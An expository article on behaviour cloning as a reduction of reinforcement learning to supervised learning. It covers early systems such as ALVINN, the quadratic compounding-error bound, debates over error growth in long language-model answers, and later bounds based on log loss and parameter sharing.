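# Behaviour cloning as a reduction of reinforcement learning to supervised learning: what it preserves and what it loses

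## What does behaviour cloning turn a decision problem into?

Behaviour cloning is a method for teaching a machine to act by imitation. An expert, usually a person but sometimes another program, performs a task while a computer records each situation and the action the expert took. A learning algorithm then fits a function that predicts the action from the situation, just as it might fit one that predicts a diagnosis from an X-ray. The machine then performs the task by taking the actions the function predicts. Engineers have used the method to steer cars, fly simulated aircraft and move robot arms. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train a language model to predict example responses to prompts, is behaviour cloning where the actions are pieces of text.

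The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the machine tries actions and receives numerical rewards. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes the two approaches by the expert's role, which is to evaluate the machine's behaviour in reinforcement learning and to demonstrate the task in imitation learning. Demonstrations allow engineers to replace a sequential decision problem with a prediction problem, for which mature tools exist. The replacement is inexact because a slightly wrong prediction changes the machine's next observation.

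### Early clones: a van and a flight simulator

The usual starting point is *ALVINN* (1988), in which Dean Pomerleau described a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. Its inputs were a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarse range-finder image. It had 29 hidden units and 45 output units, and each output unit represented a curve the van could follow. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-generated road pictures, each paired with the curve that would bring the van to the road's centre seven metres ahead. The network then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the Carnegie Mellon campus at half a metre per second.

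No human driver supplied the labels in that first version, although later authors often cite it as a classic of imitation learning. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) did use a human driver. A person drove the van for about five minutes while the network trained on the live camera image, with the person's current steering direction as the target. The network could then drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. A competent driver stays near the centre of the road, so the recording contains no examples of getting back there after a mistake, a weakness Pomerleau had already recognised in 1988. In 1991 he addressed it by shifting each image sideways in software, which gave 14 extra views of a misplaced van, and correcting the steering target for each one.

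The name comes from a separate line of work by Donald Michie, Claude Sammut and their colleagues. People who can balance a pole or fly a plane often cannot explain how they do it. Michie and Camacho (1994) reported in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data* that a learning program could still extract working rules from a record of the person's actions, and they called the resulting programs "clones". In the best-known case, *Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992), three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times on a simulator, which produced about 90,000 logged events. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes how a program turned the log into decision trees, with separate trees for the elevator, rollers, thrust and flaps in each of seven stages of the flight. The program learned from one pilot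 at a time, because pilots held the plane level in different ways. The clones flew very smoothly, since pruning the trees had removed the pilots' lapses of attention, but they could fail entirely in situations outside the recorded range.

### The parts of a decision problem

Driving a car that must stay in its lane is an example of a decision problem. The *state* $s$ is the situation at one moment, here the car's position in the lane, its heading and speed, and the bend ahead. The *action* $a$ is a steering angle. After each action the environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The *reward* $r$ is a number for each step, here 1 if the car is inside its lane and 0 if it is outside. The *horizon* $H$ is the number of decisions in one episode, so a one-minute drive with ten decisions per second has $H = 600$. The *return* is the total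 reward of the episode, here between 0 and 600. A decision problem of this form is called a Markov decision process.

A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule, possibly random, that gives an action for each state, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability it gives to action $a$ in state $s$. One episode generated by running a policy is a *rollout*. The quality of a policy is its expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\Big]$$

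Each policy also has its own distribution of visited states, written $d^{\pi}$, which gives the probability of being in each state at a random time step while running the policy. For a steady driver, this distribution is concentrated near the middle of the lane, while for a clumsy one it spreads out to the hard shoulder. Medical diagnosis has no counterpart to this, since misreading one X-ray does not alter the next patient's X-ray.

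The same definitions fit a language model. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The environment only appends the token. The horizon is the length of the response, which can run to thousands of tokens, and the reward often arrives only at the end. For instance, *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (Sheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses an automatic checker that gives a finished response 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

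### Why acting is harder to learn than predicting

In supervised learning, every example comes with the right answer, but a reinforcement learner gets only rewards. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists three difficulties that result: exploration, credit assignment, and data that are not drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

Exploration means finding rewarding behaviour. Janson's (2024) lecture *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* uses the example of a row of states with a single reward at the far end, which the learner can reach by always moving right. A policy that moves at random reaches the reward with a probability of order $3^{-S}$, where $S$ is the number of states, so the learner needs on the order of $3^{S}$ episodes before it receives any reward. With 20 states, that is about 3.5 billion episodes.

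Credit assignment is the problem of determining which earlier actions led to a later reward, good or bad. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that in most board games only the final position carries a reward, so the learner has to work out how much each move contributed to it. The car has a milder version of this problem. If it crosses the line at step 300, the bad steering may have come at step 280.

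The third difficulty is that the learner's data depend on its current policy. Successive states in a rollout are similar, and every change to the policy changes which states come up next. A supervised learner can train on one fixed dataset repeatedly, but as a reinforcement learner improves, its old data become less representative, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as a reason training can be unstable.

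### Reductions

*Error Limiting Reductions Between Classification Tasks* (Beygelzimer, Dani and colleagues, 2005) describes a *reduction* as a procedure that solves one learning task by calling a solver for a different task as a black box. It converts examples of the hard problem into examples of an easier one, gives them to any learner for the easier problem, and converts the resulting predictor back. An accompanying theorem guarantees that if the predictor has error $\varepsilon$ on the converted problem, the final solution has error at most $g(\varepsilon)$ on the original, where $g$ is a continuous function that never decreases and $g(0) = 0$. Complexity theorists mostly use reductions to show that a problem is hard, but here the aim is to solve the problem, and any improvement in solvers for the easier problem carries over to the original.

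Sorting pictures into $k$ classes is the textbook example of a reduction. One can train $k$ yes-or-no predictors, one per class, and pick a class whose predictor answers yes. *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015) gives the guarantee that an average error of $\varepsilon$ on the yes-or-no questions means an error of at most $(k-1)\varepsilon$ on the original problem. With ten classes, a 1% average error on the yes-or-no questions means at most 9% error on the original problem. But if the data are so noisy that no yes-or-no predictor can get below 20% error, the bound for ten classes is 180%, which guarantees nothing. A reduction guarantees good results only if the learner does well on the converted problem, which may not be possible.

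Langford and Zadrozny (2005), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning Performance to Classification Performance*, extended this programme to reinforcement learning by splitting an episode into $H$ classification problems. The first classifier's task is to pick the opening action that gives the highest expected return if an optimal policy takes over afterwards. The second does the same for the next step, given the first classifier's choice, and so on. They proved that the policy's total shortfall from the optimum equals the sum of the $H$ classifiers' shortfalls. They declined to conclude that "reinforcement learning is classification", because the theorem does not provide the correct labels. Finding those labels requires working out which action was best, which is the credit assignment problem.

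Behaviour cloning requires demonstrations, and other reductions of reinforcement learning to supervised learning also need some extra resource. *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, a list on Langford's blog, sorts several of them by what they require: a simulator, the ability to reset to the start, or access to an optimal policy during training.

### The cloning algorithm

The procedure itself is short:

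1. Record $n$ episodes of the expert policy $\pi^{E}$ at work. No rewards are necessary.
2. Cut the episodes into $nH$ separate pairs of a state and the action the expert took there.
3. Choose a class $\Pi$ of candidate policies, such as all settings of a given neural network, and find the member that best predicts the recorded actions.
4. Run that member as the policy.

In symbols, step 3 is

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \frac{1}{nH} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \ell(\pi, s_h^i, a_h^i)$$

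where $\ell$ is a penalty for predicting badly. Janson lists three common choices, and they behave differently when the expert does not always do the same thing in the same state.

| Loss | Penalty $\ell(\pi, s, a)$ | Best prediction if the expert's actions vary |
|---|---|---|
| 0-1 loss | 1 if $\pi(s) \neq a$, otherwise 0 | The expert's most frequent action |
| Squared loss | $\lVert \pi(s) - a \rVert^2$ | The average of the expert's actions |
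| Log loss | $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ | The expert's own probabilities |

The 0-1 loss counts the actions that differ from the expert's and suits a small set of discrete actions. Squared loss suits continuous quantities such as steering angles, but it favours the average of the expert's actions. If the expert sometimes swerves left around an obstacle and sometimes right, that average can steer straight into it. Language models are trained with log loss, summed over the tokens of the response.

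Log loss has a second reading. The *KL divergence* from a distribution $p$ to a distribution $q$ measures how badly $q$ accounts for samples drawn from $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_{a} p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The policy's expected log loss over an episode equals the KL divergence from the expert's distribution over episodes to the policy's own, plus a constant that training cannot change. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The environment's transition probabilities are the same in both distributions and cancel out, so cloning needs no model of the environment.

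The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters. Suppose the expert goes left around a tree half the time and right the other half. A policy that always goes left has infinite divergence with the expert first, because it gives no probability to going right, but a divergence of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, with the policy first. A policy that goes left, right and into the tree with equal probability has a divergence of about 0.41 with the expert first and infinite divergence with the policy first. Cloning with log loss puts the expert first, so it penalises a policy far more for leaving out something the expert does than for adding a few bad actions.

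Theorists usually assume that the class $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy, so that with enough data the prediction error can go to zero. This assumption is called *realizability*, and when it fails the class is called misspecified. For example, a driver who brakes at the sound of a horn is outside any class of policies that take only camera images as input, and more driving data will not help. Even under realizability, the number of pairs overstates how much data there is. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the standard bound on prediction error shrinks with the number of episodes $n$, not the number of pairs $nH$. The pairs within an episode depend on each other, so six hundred frames from a single drive may hold little more information than one independent example.

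### What the expert has already done

Cloning leaves exploration to the expert. In Janson's row of states, one demonstration that reaches the far end shows the learner every state that matters. The learner does not have to assign credit either. Each recorded state is labelled with the expert's action, so there is no delayed reward to spread over earlier actions. The expert, or whatever process trained the expert, did that work beforehand.

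Cloning only postpones the dependence of the data on the policy. During training the dataset is fixed, and all its states come from the expert's distribution $d^{\pi^{E}}$. Once the clone acts, the states come from its own distribution $d^{\hat{\pi}}$. Data generated by the policy in training is called *on-policy*, and data generated by any other policy is called *off-policy*. Demonstrations are off-policy data for the clone, so the error on them measures only how well it imitates the expert in states from the expert's distribution. Ross and Bagnell (2010) made this the central objection to treating imitation as ordinary supervised learning in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, and they derived a bound on the lost return that grows with the square of the horizon.

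Cloning theory also uses a different benchmark from Langford and Zadrozny, who measured a policy against the best possible one. It measures $J(\pi^{E}) - J(\hat{\pi})$, the return the clone loses relative to the expert, and Foster and colleagues stress that the expert can be any policy. If the human driver keeps the car in its lane for 540 of 600 steps, a clone that also manages 540 loses nothing by this measure. The objective does not include the reward, so it does not push the clone towards 600.

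### Where the demonstrations come from

In the cases so far, the demonstrations came from an expert other than the learner, such as a driver, a pilot or a person who writes model answers. The same objective can also be applied to demonstrations from a reinforcement-learning run. Such a run generates huge numbers of rollouts, and developers normally discard each batch after one round of updates. Sheng and colleagues saved the rollouts and trained a fresh copy of the starting model to predict them, including the incorrect responses, without access to the rewards. They call this maximum likelihood replay.

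The loss is the log loss from the table, but the conditions are much easier than for a van learning from a person. The copy has the same architecture as the model that wrote the responses, so realizability holds almost by construction. The "expert" is also a series of policies that begins at the copy's own starting point and improves a little with every batch. If the copy keeps up, each new batch comes from a policy very close to its own, so the data are nearly on-policy in practice, though strictly off-policy. A human driver's recordings don't provide this gradual path from the learner's behaviour to the expert's.

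## How fast do small errors grow once the cloned policy acts on its own?

Suppose a clone disagrees with its expert in one state out of a thousand. If a mistake had no effect on later states, a 100-step episode would contain 0.1 mistakes on average. But a mistake can take the clone to states that the expert never visited, where its error rate may be much higher. Ross and Bagnell's worst-case analysis implies that the loss in this example can be 100 times larger than if mistakes had no effect on later states.

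### The quadratic bound

The bound is easiest to state in terms of cost, which is 1 minus the reward at each step and lies between 0 and 1. For example, a car's cost is 0 when it is inside its lane and 1 when it is outside. The clone's extra cost relative to the expert therefore equals the return it loses.

Let $\varepsilon_h$ be the probability that the clone would choose a different action from the expert at step $h$, if the expert had been in control up to that point. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_H$. This is the clone's 0-1 loss on the expert's states, which an engineer can estimate from demonstrations kept out of training. The theorem, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it, is

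$$J(\pi^{E}) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le H^2 \varepsilon$$

The proof is simplest for a deterministic expert, which always takes the same action in the same state. Ross and Bagnell discuss cloning for this case, according to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020). The idea is to follow the clone up to its first mistake.

1. Run the expert and the clone side by side from the same starting state, with the same random events in the environment. Until the clone first disagrees with the expert, both are in the same states and pay the same costs.
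2. The first disagreement can come at step $h$ only if the clone disagrees in the state that the expert reaches at step $h$. The probability of this is $\varepsilon_h$, so the first disagreement comes at step $h$ with probability at most $\varepsilon_h$. This step uses the expert's state distribution, and it is the only place where the measured error enters the proof.
3. After the first disagreement the clone may be in states that no demonstration covers, and $\varepsilon$ contains no information about its behaviour there. The proof therefore assumes the worst, which is that the clone pays 1 and the expert pays 0 at step $h$ and at every step after it. That is $H-h+1$ steps, and never more than $H$. This is the price of leaving the expert's distribution.
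4. Multiply the probability by the price and add over all steps:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \varepsilon_h\,(H-h+1) \;\le\; H \sum_{h=1}^{H} \varepsilon_h \;=\; H \cdot H\varepsilon \;=\; H^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of $H$ counts the opportunities for a first mistake, and the other counts the steps over which its consequences can last.

On long tasks, the guarantee is useful only if the error rate is very low. In the one-minute drive with 600 decisions, the error rate must be below one in 360,000 to keep the guaranteed loss below a single step outside the lane. At an error rate of one in 600, the bound equals 600, which is the most any policy can lose in that drive, so it guarantees nothing. If the drive is twice as long, the error rate must fall by a factor of four to keep the same guarantee.

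### Two examples of quadratic growth

Imagine a path along the edge of a cliff. The expert never falls. The clone steps off with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, and once it has fallen it pays 1 for that step and for every later one. The probability that it has fallen by step $h$ is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^h$, so its expected cost is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^h\Big) = H - \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^H\big)}{\varepsilon}$$

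With $H = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the expected cost is about 4.9. The clone falls in roughly one episode in ten and loses an average of 51 steps when it does. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected cost would be 0.1, while the bound gives 10. The cliff example reaches only about half the bound because its mistakes are spread evenly over the episode, so a typical fall loses half the episode, whereas the proof counts the whole episode for every mistake.

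An older example comes from sequence prediction, where a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In training, the program sees the correct previous item. In use, it sees its own previous prediction. Ross and colleagues quote a result by Kääriäinen from 2006, in which a program with error rate $\varepsilon$ in training makes this many mistakes on average over a sequence of length $H$:

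$$\frac{H}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{H+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

The same numbers as before give about 4.7 mistakes. One way to derive this formula is to take a sequence made up of two symbols, in which each symbol determines the next. After one slip, the program has the wrong previous symbol, so it gets every later symbol wrong until a second slip corrects it. In a very long sequence it is therefore wrong about half the time, however small its error rate was in training.

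### What "tight" means

Ross and colleagues call the bound tight, meaning that in some problems the extra cost of a clone with error rate $\varepsilon$ grows with the square of the horizon $H$. Nobody can therefore prove slower growth from $H$ and $\varepsilon$ alone.

Even the constant can't be improved in general. In an imitation example that Ross and colleagues take from the 2010 paper, the clone's expected cost is

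$$(1-\varepsilon H)\,C^{E} + H^2\varepsilon$$

where $C^{E}$ is the expert's cost. This is the cost of a clone that ruins the entire episode with probability $\varepsilon H$ and otherwise does exactly as well as the expert. A driver who sometimes takes the wrong road at the first junction fits the description. With 100 steps, a 10% chance of error at the junction and no errors anywhere else, the average error rate is 0.1%. If the expert's cost is zero, the expected extra cost is 10, exactly the value of the bound. The average error rate can look excellent because 99 easy decisions hide one bad one.

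Tightness describes the worst problem with a given $H$ and $\varepsilon$, so it doesn't predict what will happen on a particular robot or road. It also takes the error rate as given. It doesn't establish how quickly more demonstrations reduce that rate, whether log loss changes the result, or whether any other algorithm could avoid the quadratic growth.

### Why many tasks fall short of the worst case

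Real tasks differ from the worst case in several ways. The simplest is that many disagreements with the expert are harmless. Under the 0-1 loss, a driver who changes lanes a second later than the expert has made a mistake, even though both arrive safely.

The bound also depends on the total reward available in an episode. The third step of the proof allows a loss of 1 at every remaining time step, but some tasks give only a single reward between 0 and 1, at the end of the episode. A mistake can then reduce the total reward by at most 1, and the same proof gives a bound of $H\varepsilon$, which is linear in the horizon. One example is a language model task in which the finished answer is either right or wrong.

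The most important difference is how easily the clone can recover from a mistake. Suppose that a clone off the path returns to it with probability $\rho$ at each step, and receives a penalty of 1 for each step off the path. In the cliff example, $\rho = 0$. Kääriäinen's formula corresponds to $\rho = \varepsilon$, because only another mistake can put the clone back on the path. If $\rho = 0.2$, the clone spends an average of five steps off the path after a mistake, so the expected total penalty is close to five times the number of mistakes. The table gives the expected extra penalty for $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

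| Horizon | Mistake costs one step | Recovery with $\rho = 0.2$ | Kääriäinen's formula | Cliff | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 17.7 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5.0 | 284 | 368 | 1,000 |

Doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 steps roughly doubles the cost when the clone recovers quickly, but almost quadruples it in the cliff example. By 1,000 steps, the cost in the cliff example has begun to grow more slowly than the square of the horizon, because the clone has usually already fallen and a second fall adds no further cost.

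The training error does not measure $\rho$. Two clones can have the same $\varepsilon$ on the expert's states and behave quite differently one metre to the left of them. Sometimes the environment corrects the deviation whatever the policy does, as when a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. Otherwise the clone needs to have learned how to return to the expert's states, which Pomerleau's shifted camera images were meant to teach. Recoverability, the expert's ability to recover from the clone's mistakes, is not enough, because the expert does not take over during the clone's rollout.

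### Are long answers from language models doomed?

A well-known argument against language models is the cliff example applied to text. Its best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was chief AI scientist at Meta when he made it. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, considered the probability $\varepsilon$ that any one token takes the response outside the set of correct answers. A response of $H$ tokens is then correct with probability

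$$(1-\varepsilon)^H$$

which falls exponentially with length. LeCun's slide described the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Here $\varepsilon$ means something different from before. A clone can disagree with its expert's wording and still be on the way to a correct answer, so this $\varepsilon$ may be much smaller than the 0-1 loss.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates the half-life, the length at which the chance of a correct response drops to one half. It is about 70 tokens if the per-token error probability $\varepsilon$ is 1% and about 700 if it is 0.1%. Miranda accepts the algebra but notes that it assumes the error probability is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired.

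The assumption of a constant error probability fails if most tokens are routine. Suppose a solution involves ten real decisions, each with a 2% chance of going wrong, and the other tokens just write out the consequences. The solution is then correct about 82% of the time. If it is 1,000 tokens long, the formula gives the same figure with an error probability of 0.02% per token. But if the model writes the same solution in 2,000 tokens, adding explanation but no new decisions, the chance of being correct is still 82%, while the formula predicts 67%. The chance of success depends on the number of risky decisions, which need not grow in proportion to the length of the text.

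Independence is also doubtful, and LeCun himself called it "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. If a model misreads one question in ten and answers all the others correctly, its errors all fall in the same few responses, and its success rate is 90% at any length. Fridman asked whether the model might be pulled toward the truth because so much of the training text is accurate. LeCun said no, and argued that developers can fine-tune a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that the remaining possible prompts are far too numerous to cover. This argument about covariate shift in the prompts may well be right, but it applies to short answers as much as to long ones, so it doesn't support the exponential formula.

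The most important assumption is that errors are permanent. A model that writes a wrong line in a calculation can correct it later, so whether that line took the response "outside the set of correct answers" depends on the definition. If any false statement counts, $\varepsilon$ may be sizeable, but many of these errors can be repaired and the final answer can still be right. Counting only the errors that rule out a correct final answer makes them irreparable by definition, but such errors are rare until the model commits to an answer. The argument requires $\varepsilon$ to be sizeable at every token and the errors to be irreparable, and it is hard to find one definition that gives both.

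As an alternative, Miranda proposes the table's two-state model with recovery. In that model, the chance of being on a correct path settles at $\rho/(\varepsilon+\rho)$, which is 99.5% for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\rho = 0.2$, whereas the exponential formula gives 37% at 1,000 tokens and almost zero at 10,000. Real models probably lie in between, since they repair some mistakes and never notice others. If a model repaired 99% of its mistakes, the decay would still be exponential, but the half-life would be about a hundred times longer, or 70,000 tokens instead of 700. Miranda suggests fitting both models to success rates at different lengths, using a system where a strict program, such as the proof checker Lean, tests each output. Such a checker makes recovery easier because the model can go back and try again after a failure.

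### What the measurements of task length add

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has measured how success varies with task length. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. (It measures human working time, unlike the horizon $H$, which counts decisions.) In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and concluded that models were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The update added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report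 by MIT Technology Review. In METR's earlier plot, the length of tasks that models could complete doubled about every four months, and METR found in the update that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that the problem is unfixable. They are still consistent with the formula, because a smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a longer half-life. For example, a model that succeeded half the time on tasks of 100,000 tokens would have an unrepaired error rate of about seven per million tokens. It might make very few fatal errors or repair most of the errors it makes, and we can't tell which from the time horizon alone.

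The full relation between success and task length would be more informative. Under exponential decay, if the number of tokens grows in proportion to human working time, a model with a ten-hour time horizon should succeed on 93% of one-hour tasks and 25% of 20-hour tasks. But *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates each time horizon by fitting a logistic curve, which has a different shape from exponential decay, so a test of LeCun's formula would need the success rates on individual tasks.

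The exact time horizons are also less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the estimate were ten hours, the true value could then be between about four and 23 hours.

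This evidence does not show that behaviour cloning is enough on its own, because developers also trained these models by reinforcement learning. Newsroom America credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that the faster progress may not extend to work that is harder to check.

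LeCun criticised generating answers one token at a time, which models trained with reinforcement learning still do. The quadratic bound, however, concerns a policy whose training error was measured only on the expert's states. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own rollouts, including those that contain mistakes, and directly rewards it for recovering and reaching the right answer. A cloned model can learn to recover only from demonstrations that happen to include mistakes and their corrections. Measuring how much of the improvement cloning alone could have produced would require testing the same models at the same task lengths before and after reinforcement learning.

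## Is the quadratic penalty inevitable?

The $H^2\varepsilon$ bound does not establish how fast the number of demonstrations, $n$, must grow as the task gets longer, or whether a better algorithm would need fewer. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in small problems with finitely many states. Four years later, Foster and colleagues proved that ordinary cloning with log loss avoids it for a very broad range of policies. The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the expert's policy and the scale of the rewards.

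### When every time step has its own rule

Rajaraman and colleagues considered problems with $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. They allowed the expert to follow a different rule at every time step, so a learner that sees the expert's action in a state at step 30 learns nothing about the expert's action in the same state at step 31.

Take a deterministic expert and a clone that copies every action it has seen and guesses elsewhere. If the expert is in a certain state at step $h$ with probability $p$, all $n$ demonstrations miss that state at that step with probability $(1-p)^n$. The state therefore adds at most $p(1-p)^n$ to the clone's expected error rate. This product never exceeds about $0.37/n$, because common states are almost certain to be in the data and rare ones seldom come up. Adding over the states gives an error rate of order $|\mathcal{S}|/n$, and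 the quadratic bound turns this into an expected loss of order

$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|H^2}{n}$$

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no algorithm does better by building an environment with one common state, many rare ones and a dead end. The expert's action always leads to a fresh random draw from the common and rare states. Any other action leads to the dead end, where the learner gets no reward for the rest of the episode.

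Suppose there are ten rare states, each with probability 1 in 1,000, two actions per state, and 999 demonstrations. At each step the learner has a 1% chance of being in a rare state. That state is absent from the demonstrations at that step 37% of the time, and the learner then guesses wrong half the time. The error rate is therefore about 0.18% per step, and the learner loses 8.8 units of reward over 100 steps and 33 over 200.

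Asking the expert for help during training doesn't improve the rate. A learner that departs from the expert's action lands in the dead end and can learn nothing more in that episode. So it learns most by following the expert throughout, which produces an ordinary demonstration.

This result is stronger than the tightness of the $H^2\varepsilon$ bound, because every algorithm does badly in the new environment. In Ross and Bagnell's example, a clone with a given error rate can do badly, but a cloning algorithm would learn the example perfectly from a single demonstration.

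Knowing where each action leads does help, because the learner can then plan its way back to familiar states. For this case, Rajaraman and colleagues designed an algorithm that copies the actions in half of the demonstrations. In states that half doesn't cover, it chooses actions that make its visits match those in the other half. Its loss grows no faster than $H^{3/2}$. They also proved that no algorithm with this knowledge can achieve slower than linear growth.

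The result is very different if the expert follows the same rule at every step. In the example with ten rare states, the 999 demonstrations contain 99,900 state visits, so each rare state appears about 100 times. The chance that any rare state is missing from the data is negligible, so the clone makes almost no mistakes.

### How log loss controls a whole episode

Foster and colleagues generalised this idea from lists of states to any finite class $\Pi$ of policies that contains the expert. Let $R$ be the largest possible return, with the smallest being zero. For a deterministic expert, they proved that cloning with log loss loses at most order

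$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

with high probability. The horizon $H$ does not appear separately.

The proof compares the clone and the expert over complete episodes. Write $P^{\pi}(o)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ produces the episode $o$, including all its states and actions. The squared *Hellinger distance* between two policies' episodes is

$$D_{\mathsf H}^2(P^{\pi},P^{\pi'}) = \sum_{o}\Big(\sqrt{P^{\pi}(o)}-\sqrt{P^{\pi'}(o)}\Big)^2$$

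It is 0 if the two policies produce every episode with the same probability, and 2 if they have no episode in common. Unlike the KL divergence, it stays finite when one policy gives zero probability to an episode the other can produce.

1. **Log loss picks the policy that best explains the episodes.** Since the environment's probabilities are the same for every policy, minimising the total log loss is maximum likelihood estimation for whole episodes.
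2. **A distant policy rarely wins.** Consider a policy at Hellinger distance $D$ from the expert. On an episode recorded from the expert, the square root of the ratio of the two probabilities, policy over expert, averages $1-D^2/2$. By Markov's inequality, the chance that this policy explains all $n$ episodes at least as well as the expert's own policy is at most $(1-D^2/2)^n$, which is below $e^{-nD^2/2}$. Multiplying by the number of policies in the class shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the winner satisfies

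$$D_{\mathsf H}^2(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^{E}}) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

3. **A small distance means few spoiled episodes.** Let $q$ be the probability that the clone disagrees with the expert at least once in an episode. If the clone gives probability $w$ to the expert's whole sequence of actions, then $q$ is the average of $1-w$. For a deterministic expert, the squared distance is the average of $2(1-\sqrt{w})$, which is at least as large. Hence $q \le D_{\mathsf H}^2$.
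4. **Only spoiled episodes cost anything.** If the clone agrees with the expert throughout, it collects the same return. Otherwise it loses at most $R$. The expected loss is therefore at most $Rq$.

The third step also removes covariate shift. Until the first disagreement, the expert and the clone visit the same states, so the probability of an episode without any disagreement is the same whichever is in control. Foster and colleagues use slightly looser constants and get a bound of $8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/n$.

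The older analysis has an extra factor of $H$ because it combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose a clone goes wrong in one episode in 1,000, and $H = 100$. If it is wrong at every step of that episode, its average error rate is 0.1%. If it is wrong at only one step, the rate is 0.001%. The older analysis takes the higher rate and then assumes that each mistake falls in a different episode and ruins it. This gives a loss of $0.1R$, but the clone can lose at most $0.001R$ in either case.

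Foster and colleagues showed that 0-1 loss achieves the same rate as log loss if all policies in the class are deterministic and the clone reproduces every recorded action. Log loss also works for stochastic experts.

The theorem also weakens LeCun's argument about long answers, which assumes that the error probability per token stays fixed as the answer grows. Under the theorem's assumptions, the training data set a limit on the probability of any error in the whole response. If the training responses are twice as long and the policy class is no larger, the average error probability per token must be about half as large to stay within the same limit.

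### Parameter sharing and the scale of reward

A policy class has *parameter sharing* if the same parameters determine the policy at every time step. This is true of a driving network that doesn't take the time step as input, and of a transformer, which uses the same weights at every position in the text. Without sharing, the learner chooses a separate rule from a class $\Pi_h$ for each step $h$, so $\log|\Pi|$ is a sum of $H$ terms and grows with the horizon.

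The other distinction is between *dense* rewards, where each step can give a reward of up to 1 and $R = H$, and *sparse* rewards, where $R$ stays fixed however long the episode is. Foster and colleagues summarise the four cases for a deterministic expert as follows, leaving out constants. The number in brackets is the factor that multiplies the logarithm divided by $n$ when $H = 100$, with $R = 1$ for sparse rewards.

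| | Parameter sharing | No parameter sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse rewards | $R\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ (1) | $HR\log(\max_h\lvert\Pi_h\rvert)/n$ (100) |
| Dense rewards | $H\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ (100) | $H^2\log(\max_h\lvert\Pi_h\rvert)/n$ (10,000) |

Suppose the logarithm is 10, which corresponds to about 22,000 policies, and there are 100,000 demonstrations. In the top row, where the possible return is 1, the loss is 0.0001 with parameter sharing and 0.01 without it. In the bottom row, where the possible return is 100, the losses are 0.01 and 1. In both rows, the loss is 0.01% of the possible return with sharing and 1% without. Moving from sparse to dense rewards therefore only changes the units, while giving up parameter sharing makes the problem harder.

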